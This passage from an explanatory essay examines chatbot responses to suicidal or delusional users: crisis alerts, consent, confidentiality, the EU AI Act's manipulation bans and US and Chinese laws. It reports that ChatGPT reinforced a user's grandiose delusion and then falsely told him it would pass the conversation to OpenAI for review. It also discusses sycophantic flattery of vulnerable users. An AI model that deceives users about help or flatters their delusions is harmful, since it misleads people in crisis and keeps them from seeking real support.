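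The approaches can be combined. A chatbot could acknowledge the fear, calmly say once that it does not think aircraft can take thoughts, and then turn the conversation to sleep and to the people who could help, without adopting his vocabulary. To test this, clinicians could have consenting patients with stable symptoms talk to different versions of the chatbot under supervision. They could measure how sure the patients were of the belief before and after, how distressed they felt, and whether they were willing to talk to the chatbot or a clinician again.

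Whatever the chatbot says about the user's belief, it must not promise help that doesn't exist. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and a man named Allan Brooks. Over nearly a month in 2025, ChatGPT encouraged him to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. When Adler applied OpenAI's own safety tools to the transcripts, they repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. When Brooks realised what had happened and wanted to report it, ChatGPT falsely told him that it would pass the conversation to OpenAI for review. A user who believes that staff are already reviewing his case has less reason to contact them himself or tell anyone else.

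## Consent, alerts to other people and legal duties

A referral leaves the next step to the user, who often doesn't take it. A company could instead tell someone else that the user may be in danger. This might help a user who would never call a crisis line, but it also reveals something the user may have told only the chatbot. An alert is easiest to justify when the user has agreed to it beforehand.

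### Trusted Contact

In May 2026, OpenAI began to let adult ChatGPT users agree in advance to such alerts. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and a help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, describe the steps:

1. In the settings, the user names one adult they trust, such as a friend or relative.
2. That person receives an invitation and must accept it within a week, or the feature stays off.
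3. If automated monitoring suggests that the user may be talking about suicide in a way that signals serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests how to begin.
4. Trained reviewers assess the conversation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers think the danger may be serious, ChatGPT sends the contact a short alert by email, text or app message.

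The alert names the user, mentions that they discussed suicide in a worrying way and asks the contact to check on them. It contains no transcript or details of the chat. OpenAI's guide for contacts, *Being someone's trusted contact*, advises them to ask plainly about suicide and tells them they are not solely responsible for the user's safety.

OpenAI already offered alerts to parents of teenagers with linked accounts, and this feature makes similar alerts available for adult users. According to the help page, reviewers will see a conversation under this system only if ChatGPT has warned the user. The warning also gives the user a chance to call the contact, which would probably do more good than an automated message. Users can remove their contact at any time, presumably even after the warning. This lets them change their minds, but people in a crisis may be especially likely to cancel a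 decision they made when they were well.

Leaving out the transcript protects the user's privacy, but it also means the contact cannot tell whether the user made a passing remark or described a plan for that night. An hour is also a long time in an emergency, and OpenAI warns users not to rely on the feature as an emergency service. The alerts concern only suicide, so a man who has stopped sleeping because of a delusion would not trigger one unless he also talked about killing himself.

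### Who finds the feature

OpenAI has published no figures on how many people have enrolled in Trusted Contact. A spokesperson told reporters only that there had been "good adoption", according to NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026). The reporter, Rhitu Chatterjee, used ChatGPT but had never been told about the feature, and neither had her editor or several other users she asked. A colleague created a new account and saw no mention of it. When she asked about it by voice, ChatGPT suggested she might be thinking of another app. It acknowledged the feature only after the reporters insisted it existed.

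This test was informal. OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact did not yet work in voice conversations, which may partly explain the wrong answer. The company also said ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature to someone who seems suicidal in a text conversation. That could be too late to help with that crisis, since the contact still has to see and accept the invitation.

Low enrolment could limit the benefit of alerts more than any design flaw. Roughly 1,500 in every million weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal intent. If 5% of them had an active contact (a hypothetical figure), alerts could be sent for at most 75 of them.

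Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that OpenAI should ideally offer the feature to all users before any emergency. Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who read Sophie Rottenberg's chat log, found the feature fairly simple to set up but thought it might be harder for someone very upset. She and her colleagues also held focus groups with people who had lived with suicidal thoughts or survived an attempt. Participants wanted an option like this that they could set up while thinking clearly.

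Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, was more doubtful. She said people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts may not want to enrol, because people seriously considering suicide tend to believe they burden others. Varadarajan and colleagues' survey supports her point, since the most common reason for confiding in AI was not wanting to burden or worry anyone. Lockman also doubted that a chatbot could replace a clinician's help in choosing the right contact, but she saw the feature as another opportunity for human support.

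Whiteside's participants already knew they were at risk and had accepted help from other people. Rottenberg hid her thoughts from her parents and her therapist, so someone like her might well leave the setting blank.

### Adults who have not agreed

The argument against alerting anyone without the user's agreement is that competent adults have the right to take risks with their own lives, surveillance deters people from disclosing what they feel, and false alarms harm people who were never in danger. If all three claims are true, such alerts would wrong the people they are meant to protect and might also make them less safe.

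Adults who are able to decide for themselves may climb dangerous mountains or refuse life-saving treatment, and nobody has to approve their reasons. John Stuart Mill generally opposed interfering with adults for their own good, but in *On Liberty* (1859) he allowed pulling a man back from an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. A suicidal crisis can be similar. Such crises often pass, and most people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide, so a brief intrusion may serve what the person will want a month later.

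Mill's exception doesn't cover everyone who mentions suicide. A woman with a terminal illness, for example, may have thought about her death calmly for months. England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults can make their own decisions, and treats them as lacking capacity only if an impairment of the mind leaves them unable to understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a choice. Assessors judge this largely by talking to the person, which someone reviewing a transcript cannot do.

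The claim about disclosure is plausible but largely untested for chatbots. In Koko's trial and in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, some people said they avoided human help because they feared the police or a professional's response. If these people expected a chatbot to report them, some would presumably stop mentioning suicide to it, so it would have no chance to refer them. OpenAI could check this by comparing how openly people write before and after they enrol in Trusted Contact, although people who choose to enrol are probably the least likely to be put off.

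Most automated flags for a rare danger are wrong, and human review removes only some of the errors. The harm from a false alert depends on who receives it. An unnecessary call from a friend is briefly awkward, but a controlling husband could use the alert against his wife in a custody dispute. Users can avoid alerting such people if they choose their own contact, but not if a company picks a relative from their address book.

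The case for leaving the user alone is weaker when the company helped create the danger. In English and American law, a stranger usually has no duty to rescue someone, but a person whose conduct created the danger often has to take reasonable steps to help. A company has helped create the danger if its chatbot has spent weeks agreeing with a user that his family would be better off without him. Several of the lawsuits against OpenAI allege roughly this kind of conduct. But the company can meet much of this responsibility by training the chatbot not to agree, and alerts are a poor substitute for that training, which doesn't invade anyone's privacy.

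These considerations favour offering every adult a choice about alerts when they sign up. They also permit an alert the user did not request when someone appears to be in immediate danger. That alert should go to an emergency service that can assess the person, not to a relative the company knows nothing about. OpenAI took a stricter view in August 2025, when it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

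### What therapists may disclose

Therapists also limit confidentiality, and they normally explain the limits at the start of treatment. US federal privacy rules allow them to tell someone who can help prevent a serious and imminent threat to the client or another person. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, and many other states have adopted some version of this duty. State rules vary when clients endanger only themselves, but they more often permit disclosure than require it.

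Before breaking a confidence, a therapist can ask about the client's intentions, agree on a plan for getting through the night, or ask permission to call a relative. A company's reviewers may know nothing about the person beyond the transcript, and OpenAI's reviewers aim to finish within an hour.

Trusted Contact lets users choose who is alerted, whereas a therapist can disclose a danger to someone the client didn't choose. But chatbot users have less protection in other ways. American federal courts generally cannot force a therapist to reveal what a client said in treatment, but they can order a company to produce chat logs. The company also has no professional duty of confidentiality, only its privacy policy and general data protection law. Someone who uses a chatbot as a therapist may wrongly expect a therapist's discretion and duty of care.

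### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans two practices that bear on chatbots. The bans have applied since February 2025, and penalties for breaking them since August of that year. The first, Article 5(1)(a), covers AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", in wording quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. To fall under the ban, a system must meet these further conditions:

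- It has the aim or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- The person makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or others.

The European Commission's guidelines also require a plausible causal link between the technique, the change in behaviour and the harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

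Suppose a man with bipolar disorder who recently lost his job tells a general-purpose chatbot that he will put his savings into an invention. For three weeks the chatbot calls the idea brilliant, and he spends the money.

The harm would probably qualify as significant. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes that significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Its severity, its cumulative effects, the person's vulnerability and whether it can be undone all help determine whether harm is significant.

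It is less clear whether the chatbot used a banned technique, since its flattery came from training and nobody at the company wanted him to lose money. The lack of intent may not be a defence, because DLA Piper (2025), summarising the draft guidelines, explains that a system can deploy manipulative techniques without any human intending to deceive. The company could still argue that a side effect of training is not "purposeful", but that argument would be weaker if the company had found the sycophancy in its own tests and released the model anyway.

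Article 5(1)(a) requires that he made a decision he would not otherwise have made. This is the hardest condition to meet, because he brought the plan to the chatbot himself. Reinforcing an existing belief can count as manipulation under the DeepMind definition, but it meets this condition only if it changed his decision. His messages might show that he had been about to drop the plan, but in many cases of sycophancy there will be no such evidence.

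Article 5(1)(b) avoids this difficulty. It bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, as EPR, a European network of disability services, explains. The ban again applies only if the system distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm, but the system need not use a manipulative technique. The Act relies on a definition of disability based on long-term impairment, so bipolar disorder would probably count, but grief or a week without sleep probably would not. The ban therefore protects people with lasting conditions better than people in a temporary crisis, who may be just as easy to influence.

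A regulator would also have to show that the chatbot exploited his illness, and it probably didn't if it flatters everyone in the same way. The case would be much stronger against a companion app that detected his elevated mood and used it to sell him an expensive upgrade.

Most everyday sycophancy therefore seems to fall outside Article 5. The ban is much more likely to apply to a firm that secretly instructs a chatbot to sell unsuitable investments, since the firm deliberately deceives customers and may change what they buy. The ban covers companies that use AI systems as well as those that supply them, so the firm could not simply blame the model's developer. Article 5 does not require companies to refer anyone to human help, and showing a crisis line's number would not make a manipulative chatbot lawful.

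### Rules in the United States and China

American states have written more specific rules. California's are in *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), and New York's main duty is in *Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025). Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* describes how New York enforces that duty. Illinois regulates who may offer therapy. The table shows how the laws in force in late 2026 apply to adults.

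| State | In force since | Main duty | Enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | January 2026 | Maintain a protocol that refers users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm to crisis services | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| New York | November 2025 | Make reasonable efforts to detect such statements, and refer the user to crisis services | Attorney general; up to $15,000 a day |
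| Illinois | August 2025 | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and they may not leave therapeutic decisions or conversations to AI | State regulator; up to $10,000 per violation |

Under California's definition, a companion chatbot must be capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, conclude that some general assistants are likely to qualify, even though companies don't sell them as companions.

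New York also requires a notice that the user is not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation (at most once a day) and at least every three hours after that, according to Counsel Stack's *New York § 1702 (Notifications)* (2026). The rule applies to adults, including isolated ones whom frequent reminders might harm. California's three-hour reminder covers only users the company knows to be minors.

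On 10 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which replaces the state's existing rules for minors. Most of its duties begin in July 2027. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that companies will have to alert parents to a threat of self-harm. According to Eichen and Leong, when the threat is credible and imminent, the company can either alert a parent whose account is linked or instead offer the child direct access to a crisis line. California requires no similar alert for adults. The law will still affect them, because companies must either determine every user's age or apply the children's protections to everyone. An adult who wants to discuss a private crisis may first have to accept an age check.

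Another California bill would restrict adults directly. CalMatters' *AB 1988* (2026) describes a compulsory pause in the conversation after a user credibly states an intent to harm themselves or others. According to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading AB 1988 (Pellerin)* (2026), after several such statements within 72 hours the company would suspend the account until a human had reviewed it. The pause is meant to interrupt rumination and encourage the user to seek human help. It might do so for some people, but it would leave others with nobody to talk to, and regular users would learn not to mention suicide. The Assembly passed the bill in May 2026 and sent it to the Senate.

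Illinois limits AI therapy but does not ban talking about feelings with a chatbot. The law exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, so its application is unclear when a user, like Rottenberg, tells a general assistant to act as a therapist. California's SB 903 would have prohibited offering psychotherapy through companion chatbots, including by claiming that a chatbot is a therapist (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026). The Senate passed it 40 to 0, but the governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026).

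China has proposed the most interventionist approach. In December 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and emotional interaction. If a user explicitly threatened suicide or self-harm, a person would have to take over the conversation, and the company would have to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The draft would also ban emotional manipulation and require a reminder after two hours of continuous use. The final rules may differ, but the draft shows what a compulsory warm handoff might look like. Users would probably be as divided about it as respondents were in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey.

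### Duties to refer and duties to prove

California and New York require companies to refer suicidal adults to crisis services, but neither state requires evidence that anyone uses those services or is safer as a result. From July 2027, companies must tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many referral notices they issued and what protocols they follow. The number of notices is a poor measure of success because wrongly flagging healthy users increases it, and a notice that users ignore counts as much as one that leads to a phone call.

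California also requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". This is the closest its law for adults comes to a standard of proof, but it covers detection, not what happens afterwards. The audits in Adam's Law concern children and check whether companies comply with the law. The EU applies a stricter test to chatbots that qualify as medical devices, for example because a company sells them as a treatment for depression. The maker must have clinical evidence that the product is safe and performs as intended. This test usually doesn't apply to a general assistant marketed without medical claims, even if far more people in distress use it.

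A legislature could require companies to ask a sample of referred users a day later whether they had contacted anyone, and to report the share who had. It could also ask large companies to assign referral messages at random and publish the results. Koko's trial needed only an automated script to assign messages, so the cost would not be prohibitive. To ask follow-up questions, companies would have to record who had been in crisis, at least briefly, but they could publish totals without identifying anyone. California already forbids personal information in its annual reports.
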